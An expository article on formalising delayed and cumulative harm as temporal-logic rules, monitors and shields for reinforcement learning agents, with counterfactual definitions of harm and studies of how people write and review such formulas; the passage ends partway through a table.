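# Turning everyday ideas of delayed and cumulative harm into formal safety monitors for learning agents

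## Temporal logic, monitors and shields

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things unfold over time. Engineers use it to write requirements that a program can check. A monitor is a program that follows a running system step by step and reports whether the system has broken a requirement. A shield blocks or replaces actions that would break one. Since the late 2010s, researchers have attached shields to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error and can do damage while they learn.

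Many of the rules people want learning agents to follow concern delayed or cumulative harm. Delayed harm appears some time after the action that made it unavoidable or likely. Cumulative harm adds up over many exposures, each of which may be tolerable alone. People state these rules in ordinary words, such as "not for too long" or "not again so soon", which someone then has to translate into a formula.

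### One sentence, three rules

The instruction "do not keep a worker in loud noise for too long" is ambiguous even if we divide the day into equal steps, each either loud or quiet, and define "too long" as more than two loud steps. The limit could apply to loud steps in a row, to loud steps within any four consecutive steps, or to loud steps in the whole run.

| Six steps of work | More than two in a row? | More than two within any four? | More than two in total? |
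|---|---|---|---|
| loud, quiet, quiet, loud, quiet, loud | no | no | yes |
| loud, loud, quiet, loud, loud, quiet | no | yes | yes |
| loud, loud, loud, quiet, quiet, quiet | yes | yes | yes |

A schedule that repeats two loud steps and one quiet step all day never breaks the limit on consecutive loud steps, even though the worker spends two thirds of the day in noise.

The American workplace noise rule, in eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, limits a weighted total. It allows eight hours a day at 90 decibels, four at 95, two at 100 and one at 105. When the noise level varies during the day, the employer divides the time spent at each level by the time allowed at that level and adds the fractions. The sum must not exceed one. For example, four hours at 90 decibels and two at 95 add up to one. The order of the hours and the breaks between them do not affect the sum.

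What counts as loud is also a choice. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, recommends a limit of 85 decibels over an eight-hour shift and halves the allowed time for every 3 decibels above that. At 100 decibels, its recommended limit is 15 minutes, while the legal limit is two hours.

### Traces, operators and formulas

To write such a rule formally, an author first lists atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no statements about one step, such as "the noise is loud". A trace records, in order, the set of propositions that hold at each step. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) follow a robot through an office, and its trace begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. They add an entry only when some proposition changes, though they mention sampling at fixed intervals as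 an alternative. Rules about duration, such as the noise rule, need fixed intervals. If entries appear only at changes, a minute of loud noise and six hours of it both leave a single entry, and no formula over that trace can distinguish them.

An infinite trace either satisfies a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula or violates it. LTL formulas combine propositions using the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and operators for time.

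| Formula | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| G quiet ("always") | quiet now and at every later step | quiet forever | quiet, quiet, loud, then quiet forever |
| F break ("eventually") | a break now or at some later step | work, work, break, then work forever | work forever |
| X quiet ("next") | quiet at the following step | loud, quiet, then anything | quiet, loud, then anything |
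| muffs U quiet ("until") | quiet comes at some step, and the worker wears ear muffs at every step before it | loud with muffs, loud with muffs, quiet, then anything | loud with muffs, loud without muffs, quiet, then anything |

More exactly, a trace satisfies p U q at step i if q holds at some step j ≥ i and p holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j. F p ("eventually p") abbreviates true U p, and G p ("always p") abbreviates ¬F ¬p. Everyday "until" leaves open whether the awaited event ever happens, but the LTL operator requires q to hold eventually. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls the operator "strong" for that reason. A worker who wears muffs forever in noise that never stops violates "muffs U quiet".

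With these pieces the in-a-row reading becomes

G ¬(loud ∧ X loud ∧ X X loud)

or, in words, there is no step at which it is loud now, loud at the next step and loud at the one after. Another author might write G((loud ∧ X loud) → X X ¬loud), so that two loud steps oblige the third to be quiet. The two formulas are semantically equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same traces. Semantic equivalence to a reference formula is the usual test of a correct translation. The shorter G(loud → X X ¬loud) looks like a tidier version and fails the test, because it also forbids the harmless sequence loud, quiet, loud.

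Equivalence only ever compares one formula with another, though. If the speaker had the day's total in mind, both of the equivalent formulas are wrong in the same way. A difference of this kind, between what a person meant by a rule and what the formal rule permits or forbids, is a specification gap. (LTL can express the window and total readings too, for fixed numbers, but counting exposure this way makes for long formulas.)

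Small slips in notation can make a formula mean something very different from what was intended, and specialists make them. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must avoid an epoxy floor, and they write the requirement as ¬G epoxy. That means "not always on the epoxy", so a robot could satisfy it while spending all but one step there. The formula they need is G ¬epoxy. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, want a robot to stay out of a conference room whenever the room is busy, but their formula lacks a pair of brackets. Under the usual conventions it means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the first step. A robot that enters the busy room at step two satisfies it. Human readers will guess the intent in both cases, but as Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) point out, a tool applies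 the formula it has, whether or not the author wanted the resulting behaviour.

LTL handles only discrete steps and true-or-false propositions. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on measured quantities in continuous time, with thresholds in place of propositions and time intervals on the operators. In a typical requirement from Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a signal must always stay below 6 in magnitude, and after a trigger it must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. For noise, one could write G F[0, 2h](level ≤ 90), which requires that every two-hour stretch contain a moment at 90 decibels or less. STL also gives each run a number, called its robustness, that measures the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula. If the quietest moment of the worst two hours measured 87 decibels, the robustness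 is 3; if it measured 94, the robustness is −4. A one-second lull is enough to satisfy this formula, so requiring a proper break takes a stronger one, for instance G F[0, 2h] G[0, 15min](level ≤ 90).

### What a monitor can and cannot report

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor observes only finitely many steps. The standard solution is to use three verdicts. The monitor outputs "true" if every infinite continuation of the steps so far satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, builds such monitors as small automata with a finite set of states, a rule for changing state at each new step, and one output per state.

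The in-a-row rule needs four states. States 0, 1 and 2 count the current run of loud steps, and the fourth state is "broken". A loud step moves the automaton to the next state and a quiet step sends it back to 0, but once it reaches "broken" it stays there. Starting in state 0, it handles a six-step trace as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | loud | quiet | loud | loud | loud | quiet |
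| State after the step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | broken | broken |
| Verdict | ? | ? | ? | ? | false | false |

The quiet sixth step does not undo the violation. Bollig proves the general result that "true" and "false" verdicts are permanent. This monitor never outputs "true", because three loud steps could follow any quiet period, however long.

This asymmetry matches the distinction in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) between safety properties, which rule out a "bad thing", and liveness properties, which require a "good thing". When a run violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. All three noise rules are safety properties, since each is broken at a particular loud step. Any finite record can be extended to satisfy a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen.

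A monitor can confirm "the worker eventually gets a break", or F break, as soon as a break occurs, but it can never report that the formula has failed. To output "false", it would need every continuation to violate the formula, and however long the worker has gone without a break, a continuation that opens with one satisfies it. No finite record confirms or refutes "breaks keep coming forever", or G F break, so the monitor outputs "?" forever. Alpern and Schneider split "p until q", or p U q, into a safety part (p does not lapse before q arrives) and a liveness part (q arrives), and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

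*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) classes a demand for an answer within five time units as a safety property, because the failure is plain once the deadline has passed. "A break within four steps" can be checked in the same way, but somebody has to choose the number four, which was not in the original sentence.

Even for a safety property, a violation is only guaranteed to show at some finite point, which may be too late for anyone to act on it. A monitor can correctly check "no worker loses their hearing" and still report a violation years after the exposure that caused it.

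### Learning agents and shields

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that move. For example, an agent might assign a worker to a noisy press or a quiet storeroom. The states record where the worker is and whether the press is running, and the actions are "press" and "store". If the agent picks "press", the machine might run loudly with probability 0.9 and stand idle with probability 0.1. The reward is the number of parts finished. The agent looks for a policy, a choice of action for each state, that maximises the expected return. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define the return as the sum of γᵗ·rₜ over all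 steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This reward does not depend on hearing, so the best policy keeps the worker at the press. The designer can add a penalty, but Könighofer and colleagues note that penalties do not guarantee safety, because the agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and even a trained agent may pick an unsafe one. Delay also weakens the penalty. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives 1,000 steps after the action is discounted to about 0.04 when the agent chooses.

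Rules about time raise a second difficulty. Whether a step is "the third loud step in a row" depends on history, but in a Markov decision process the next state depends only on the present state and action. The standard remedy is to pair each state of the process with a state of the monitor's automaton. "At the press after no loud steps" and "at the press after two" then become different states, so the agent, or whatever supervises it, can treat them differently.

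A monitor attached to this agent outputs "false" after the third loud step, while a shield prevents that step. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can come before the agent's choice and give the agent a list of safe actions, which leaves out "press" after two loud steps. Or it can come after the agent's choice and replace only unsafe actions. Either way, the agent is otherwise free to pursue its reward.

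Blocking the last step is not always enough. Suppose the only way out leads through the press hall and takes one loud step. After two loud steps the worker can no longer leave in time, so the shield has to act after one. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A shield computes such points of no return in advance from a world model, which describes how the environment responds to actions, so its guarantee is only as good as that model. If some situation offers no safe action, no shield exists for the rule. Könighofer and colleagues see relaxing the requirement, where possible, as the only practical solution.

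### Five points where meaning can be lost

A rule about harm goes through five stages from spoken sentence to blocked action, and something can go wrong at each.

1. The idea of harm can be too narrow, as when a rule against hearing loss overlooks the accident that happens because a worker could not hear a warning.
2. The choice of propositions can miss what the speaker cared about, as when "loud" means 90 decibels to the software and 85 to the doctor, or when the meter hangs far from the worker's ear.
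3. The formula can allow or forbid the wrong traces, as when a limit on loud steps in a row stands in for a limit on the day's total.
4. The world model can be false, so that a shield sends the worker to a "quiet" storeroom where a compressor now runs.
5. The enforcement can come after the last safe action has gone, or replace the forbidden action with one that does some other damage.

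## What counts as harm

People usually call an action harmful when it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. A trace records only what happened, so it doesn't include the alternative needed for this comparison.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

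In their model, half of all patients are "robust", meaning that they would recover without treatment. Independently of that, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. For every 100 patients, this gives:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

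Treatment 2 saves ten more people and kills ten who would have recovered. Doctors, according to Richens and colleagues, consistently prefer treatment 1.

Their definition measures harm as a loss compared with a default action ā, which here is no treatment. If an agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

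where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced for this person, and U is the person's utility. Outcomes worse than the actual one count as zero. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of being robust, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.1, while that of treatment 1 is 0.

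Benefit has the same definition with the signs reversed, and benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Here that gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility. This correction can greatly reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cuts expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

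### A default action or a default utility

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say an action causes harm under two conditions. The outcome must fall below a default level of utility, and taking that action rather than some alternative must have caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues use a broad notion of cause. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so if we simply compare the two outcomes, the heart attack did no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold some facts fixed while changing the supposed cause. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. For similar cases, Richens and colleagues have a second version of their definition that leaves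 chosen causal paths out of the comparison. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller could choose the paths to get the verdict they want.

Neither account treats every failure to benefit someone as harm. Keeping a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to another person doesn't harm that person, unless they had a claim to the clubs. But the accounts disagree on other cases.

| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
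|---|---|---|
| A doctor gives the standard treatment and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction | No harm if the standard treatment is the default, harm if the default is no treatment | Harm |
| An officer leaves a soldier to drown and a sniper shoots the soldier; a second sniper would have done so if the officer had attempted a rescue | The officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died anyway | The officer did harm |
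| A thief takes a man's money and a colleague replaces it | Harm equal to the sum stolen, if only the theft's direct effect counts | No harm, if the default is what he had at the start |
| A patient dies after treatment 1 | No harm compared with no treatment | Harm, if treatment 2 would have saved the patient |

Beckers and colleagues raise the allergic reaction as an objection. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline, and that any action does zero harm compared with itself. They offer the other three cases as counterexamples to the rival definition. The last is the strongest counterexample for medicine. In the model above, 16 of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1 would have survived on treatment 2, yet people would normally call treatment 1 less effective for them, not harmful.

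Both definitions require a default. "Do not harm the patient" does not specify one, so whoever turns the sentence into a formula has to add it.

### Why one trace cannot settle the matter

Suppose a hospital's monitor records the propositions "sick", "treatment 2" and "dead". Two patients fall ill, receive treatment 2 and die, so their traces are identical. Only one of them was robust, and the treatment harmed only that patient. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) states that whether a trace satisfies an LTL formula does not depend on any other trace. Every LTL formula over these three propositions therefore gives both patients the same verdict. If the monitor flags every death after treatment 2, it flags 20 patients in 100, ten of them wrongly. If it flags none of these deaths, it misses the ten patients whom the treatment harmed. A monitor could enforce "never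 give treatment 2", but its author would already have to know that treatment 2 is the harmful one.

Rewards have a similar limit. Richens and colleagues consider any objective that scores only the context, the action and the outcome. They prove that, under mild conditions, a change in how actions affect outcomes can make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change. Harm is needless when another action would serve the user at least as well on average and do less harm.

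One remedy is to observe more. If a blood test identified robust patients, for example, "robust" could become a proposition and the two traces would differ. But few real conditions have a test that shows what would have happened without treatment, so a monitor needs a substitute.

A program could calculate the proposition "harmed" from a causal model of the disease and add it to the trace. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) introduces a logic for such calculations. Given an observed path, it can express how likely a temporal formula would have been to hold under, say, a different policy. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) combines temporal and counterfactual operators and outlines a procedure for checking traces, including those of reinforcement learning agents.

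The model is hard to get. A trial of treatment 2 would show that half of untreated patients live and 20% of treated patients die. Perhaps all of those 20% would have lived untreated, or perhaps none would, so the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. A trial of treatment 1 would produce the same figures, so telling the treatments apart requires knowing how they work. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, explain that even a randomised trial can only bound the share of people harmed, because nobody receives both treatments at once. Measuring patients' traits tightens the bounds, and the blood test for robustness would narrow them to exactly 10% for treatment 2 and 0% for treatment 1.

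Studying the agent does not solve this problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that observing an agent's behaviour reveals only approximately how much harm the agent's internal model predicts. Even under a correct model, the probability that the dead patient was harmed is 50%, and someone must choose a cut-off to turn that into a yes-or-no answer.

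**A rule that compares traces.** HyperLTL extends LTL with "for all traces" and "there is a trace", so it can compare runs. A monitor for such rules has to process sets of traces, as *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) points out. One could require that no treated patient dies while a matching untreated patient lives. But the match is a different person, whose survival does not show that the treatment caused the death. Half of untreated patients survive, so almost any death after treatment 1 would have a surviving match, and the rule would attribute deaths to treatment 1 that it did not cause. Comparing traces makes more sense in a simulator, which can repeat a run with the same random numbers and change only the action. If the simulator is accurate, that pair of traces is the right comparison.

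A fixed threshold avoids comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The workplace noise limit caps exposure, which a meter can record, so nobody has to work out whether a given worker would have gone deaf anyway. That makes it easy to monitor, but its value depends on how well exposure predicts damage. A threshold on outcomes is cruder, because it flags deaths that no action could have prevented and misses losses that leave a person above the line. Richens and colleagues give the example of a lottery winner who loses half the money to a thief and is still rich.

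Some statisticians would give up the individual comparison on principle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct three options for latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have latent disease.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop a strain that resists strong drugs.
- With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a strain that resists weak drugs, which is worse than latent disease but better than the other resistant strain.

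Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would, so a hospital that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would end up with a worse option than it started with.

The circle arises because the baseline moves after each trial. If the default remains giving no treatment, the definition of Richens and colleagues gives each option a single number, so the options can be ranked without a circle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which trials can estimate. This also avoids the circle, but it rates treatments 1 and 2 as equal.

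### The date of the verdict

In the tuberculosis example, the worst outcome is death within one year. Five sixths of the untreated patients still have latent disease at that point, and it may become active later, so a check after five years could favour a different option.

Measuring the outcome at a later date can also make harm disappear. Suppose a thief steals a man's golf clubs moments before a second thief would have taken them. Immediately after the theft, the man is worse off than if the first thief had stayed away. A few minutes later, he is no worse off, because the second thief would have taken the clubs anyway. Similarly, if the outcome is whether a patient is alive a century from now, no treatment counts as harmful, because the patient would be dead by then with or without it.

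In an example from Yan and colleagues, a drug affects health both directly and indirectly, through a side effect. In half of the population, the direct effect lowers health from 1 to 0 and the indirect effect restores it to 1. In the other half, the direct effect raises health from 0 to 1 and the indirect effect returns it to 0. Overall the drug harms nobody, though each path harms half the population. If the direct effect occurred in the first month and the indirect effect in the second, a check after one month would find half the population harmed, but a check after two months would find nobody harmed.

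This is a problem for monitors because their "false" verdicts are permanent. A rule against harm therefore has to specify when harm is assessed, or count harm at any time even if something later makes up for it. Assessing early misses damage that is still developing, while assessing late mixes the damage with the effects of everything else that has happened since.

### A harm rate at every step

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the comparison into the agent's training. At each step they compare the chosen action a with a reference action a′. The harm rate is the probability, among people in state x, that a gives a worse immediate outcome:

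HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

In the opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the average harm rate to a quarter.

The method first estimates the harm rate for every recorded decision and subtracts β times that rate from the outcome. A standard algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, then learns a policy from the adjusted data. To estimate the rate, Li and colleagues assume that the two possible outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The harm rate depends heavily on ρ, which can't be estimated from data because nobody experiences both outcomes. If action a is better by 1 on average and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1,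 the harm rate is 24% when ρ is 0, 16% when ρ is 0.5, and zero when ρ is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ.

They did so on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. The ranges below cover ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Harm penalty β = 3 | 5.317 to 5.701 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
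| Harm penalty β = 5 | 5.085 to 5.246 | 0.081 to 0.113 |
| Harm penalty β = 7 | 4.901 to 5.095 | 0.065 to 0.077 |
| Treatment choices in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |

The largest penalty cuts the harm rate by 71 to 76% and lowers the outcome by 16 to 19%. Li and colleagues call the outcomes comparable, which understates the loss. The policy that ignores harm has the same harm rate at every ρ, although by their formula the rate should change. The evaluation may have used a single value of ρ throughout, in which case the table shows how ρ affects training but not how it affects the measured harm.

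In a simulation with simple linear dynamics, too large a penalty worsens the outcome without further reducing the average size of the loss. At β = 0.1, the average loss falls from 0.126 to 0.070, and the outcome drops only slightly, from 2.304 to 2.264. At β = 0.5, the loss is 0.043 and the outcome is 1.712. Raising β to 0.9 leaves the loss at 0.043 but lowers the outcome to 0.981, well below the 1.548 that random choices achieve.

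The method has a more basic limitation with delayed harm, because it compares only the immediate outcomes at each step. Suppose a worker feels equally well after an hour at a noisy press or an hour in a quiet storeroom, but the press causes hearing loss that appears ten years later. On the day of the exposure, the harm rate of choosing the press is zero. When the loss appears, the method compares the actions available then, and the worker's hearing is already damaged under all of them. The loss can still lower the agent's return as a discounted bad outcome, but the harm penalty never applies to it.

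## How well people write and check temporal rules

Once people agree on what counts as harm, someone has to write the rule as a formula, and ideally someone else checks it. In experiments, people make errors at high rates on both tasks, even when the formula fits on one line.

### Writing and reading short formulas

Greenman and colleagues began their research after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Two of them noticed it, but the speaker and the rest of the audience apparently did not. To find out how common such mistakes are, the researchers ran four rounds of surveys between 2020 and 2022.

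In round 1, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. Software steered the students towards questions that produced disagreement. The later rounds used the most revealing questions, and students from the next two years of the course answered 19 each. In round 3, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, most of whom worked in formal methods, each answered nine questions drawn at random from the same pool. The students in round 4 explained their reasoning aloud, which helped to separate careless slips from misunderstandings.

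The three tasks were to write an LTL formula for an English sentence, describe a formula in English, and decide whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The questions were about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. A participant's formula counted as correct if it was semantically equivalent to the reference.

| Round | Participants | Wrong answers when writing LTL | Wrong answers when reading LTL |
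|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (2021) | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students | 47% | 24% |

In every round, people made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. But the reading error rates may be too low, because an English answer can hide a misunderstanding. Someone who describes "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" has only replaced the symbols with words, and may still be wrong about which traces the formula allows.

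The researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble, so the writing figures do not estimate how often people get an average formula wrong. Some errors also came from ambiguous English. In round 2, 18 of the wrong formulas were right under another reasonable reading of the sentence. "Blue will turn on", for example, might mean that blue is on now or later, or that it is off now and changes. But the formulas were far simpler than most real requirements, and the researchers tested in round 3 still got 16 of 58 wrong.

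### How the common errors let harm through

Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into a catalogue of misconceptions. The table below applies four of these misconceptions to rules about harm. In the second row, W is a weaker "until", where p W q holds if p U q holds or if p holds forever.

| Error | Rule | Intended formula | Mistaken formula | Harmful trace that the mistaken formula allows |
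|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | Wear ear muffs whenever it is loud | G(loud → muffs) | loud → muffs | quiet at first, then loud without muffs forever |
| An "until" that need never end | Do not keep a worker in loud noise until relief arrives | ¬(loud W relief) | ¬(loud U relief) | loud forever, and relief never arrives |
| Right condition, wrong step | Check the patient one step after every dose | G(dose → X check) | G(dose → check) | dose and check in the same step, then no more checks |
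| "Eventually" taken to mean the first time | Give the drug exactly once | (¬drug) U (drug ∧ X G ¬drug) | F(drug ∧ X G ¬drug) | drug, drug, drug, then no more |

Errors with "always", mostly omissions, were the most common kind when people wrote formulas. They affected 47 of 285 answers in round 2, 7 of 58 in round 3 and 10 of 55 in round 4. Without a temporal operator, a formula describes only the first step of a trace, but people seem to assume that a rule applies at all times unless it says otherwise, as it would in English.

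It is also easy to forget a second "always" inside the formula. "After an allergic reaction, never give the drug again" translates to G(reaction → G ¬drug). The shorter G(reaction → ¬drug) forbids the drug only while the reaction lasts, so it would allow another dose as soon as the symptoms cleared.

The formula p U q ("p until q") requires q to happen eventually, but about half of the students in round 2 and nine of the 11 in round 4 treated it as true even if q never happens. Often this mistake only makes a rule stricter than its author meant. For example, "muffs U quiet" is violated if the noise never stops, even if the muffs stay on.

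The effect reverses after a "not". The second rule, ¬(loud U relief), is meant to give the worker a quiet step before relief arrives. Endless noise without relief does not satisfy "loud U relief", so it satisfies the negation, and the formula permits the worst case. Someone who believes that endless noise counts as "loud until relief" would expect the formula to forbid it. The same reversal happens on the left of an "if … then".

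**Some participants wrote the right condition but applied it to the wrong step.** In English, "if the nurse gives a dose, the nurse checks the patient" suggests that the check follows the dose. In LTL, both sides of the arrow refer to the same step unless the operator X ("next") moves one of them to the following step. Without X, the formula requires a check at the moment of the dose. That check can't reveal a reaction that starts one step later, so the formula misses the delayed harm it was meant to catch. Participants made the same mistake with "and", writing p ∧ q where they meant "p and then q".

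**"Eventually" taken to mean the first time.** The mistaken formula in the last row says that some dose is the last one. People who write it assume that F picks out the first dose, but any suitable step satisfies F. Any number of doses can therefore come before that step, which makes the error dangerous for cumulative harm. Twelve students in round 2, two formal methods researchers in round 3 and three students in round 4 made it, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

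All the students took the same course with the same instructor at one American university, so students taught differently might make different errors. They had no particular system in mind and no tool to show them example traces. Such a tool might have caught some mistakes, but not if the student had built the same misunderstanding into the system.

### Judging whether a rule keeps an agent safe

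The person who approves a robot's rules is often not the person who wrote them. Supporters of temporal logic often argue that it helps in such cases because people can read a formula but not a neural network. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made claims of this sort and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

They then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Participants saw a starting map and an STL rule that constrained blue's movements, and chose one of three answers:

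- the rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins
- the rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it
- the rule is invalid, because some plan that obeys it loses

Suppose a rule requires blue to reach the flag within 10 steps and be home within 20. If a red agent stands near the route, the rule is invalid, because a path that runs into the red agent also obeys it. The rule has this specification gap even if another path that obeys it wins.

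Each participant judged 30 of 60 rules. The mean score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%, and someone who picked one of the three answers at random would have scored about 33%. The three-way choice makes the test somewhat harsh, since rejecting a bad rule for the wrong reason counted as a wrong answer. But the participants' errors also leaned in a dangerous direction.

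Participants judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but more often than not they misjudged rules that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large, at 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who reviews safety rules this way will approve rules that permit harm, as long as they also permit something harmless.

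Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the trace questions from the LTL surveys. Participants did well when the trace satisfied the formula, but when it didn't, correct answers no longer significantly outnumbered wrong ones in the last round.

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. They were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to be useful in practice. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence in a rule was poor evidence that it was sound.

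Rules appeared as formulas, as English text with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented, or as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. The difficulty seems to lie in working out everything a rule allows, which is just as hard in English. Rule length and nesting depth had no significant effect either, although no rule was very long.

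The task was artificial in ways that limit these conclusions. Everyone was new to it and had only a short tutorial. Participants earned more for correct answers but lost nothing for approving a bad rule, whereas a real reviewer might lose a job over one. They also had no experience of how often such rules turn out to be sound. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were too few to represent experts, and people who check systems for a living might do better. But real settings are harder in other ways, because other agents move and nobody can define "winning" as precisely.

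### Making reviewers produce example runs

If reviewers go wrong because they stop at the first good plan, making them explore more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a similar game. Blue now had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player, and participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

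One group only judged ten rules. The other two had to support every answer with runs they drew on the grid. Calling a rule valid required three runs that obeyed it and won, and calling it invalid required one run that obeyed it and lost. In one of these two groups, a monitor checked each run against the rule and rejected those that broke it.

| Group | Mean score | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
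| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, checked by a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

People who drew runs took roughly twice as long, but the differences in score were not significant. With only 16 to 18 people per group before exclusions, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Guessing between two answers would give 50% on average, so the overall mean of 65% is less impressive than it looks next to the earlier 45%.

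The runs people drew help explain the result. Without feedback, 34% of them broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. This makes sense because an invalid rule can still permit three winning runs, and drawing them doesn't reveal whether it also permits a losing one. Some participants rejected an invalid rule because of a losing run that the rule already forbade, so they reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

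This time, participants did not do significantly worse on invalid rules than on valid ones, so the bias towards approval may depend on the task. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either.

One participant had a better strategy. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and asked whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues recommend training people to search for such cases, or having software find them. STL's robustness score could help by identifying runs that only just satisfy a rule, which are good candidates for a reviewer to inspect.

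### Teaching, and runs that end

Later surveys confirm that writing is the hardest task and suggest that teaching matters a lot. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) collected five new sets of answers for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The first three groups below worked mainly with LTLf, a version of LTL for traces that end, and the last two worked with ordinary LTL.

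| Group | Wrong when writing | Wrong when reading | Wrong when judging one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students at a British university, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| 18 students at the same university, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
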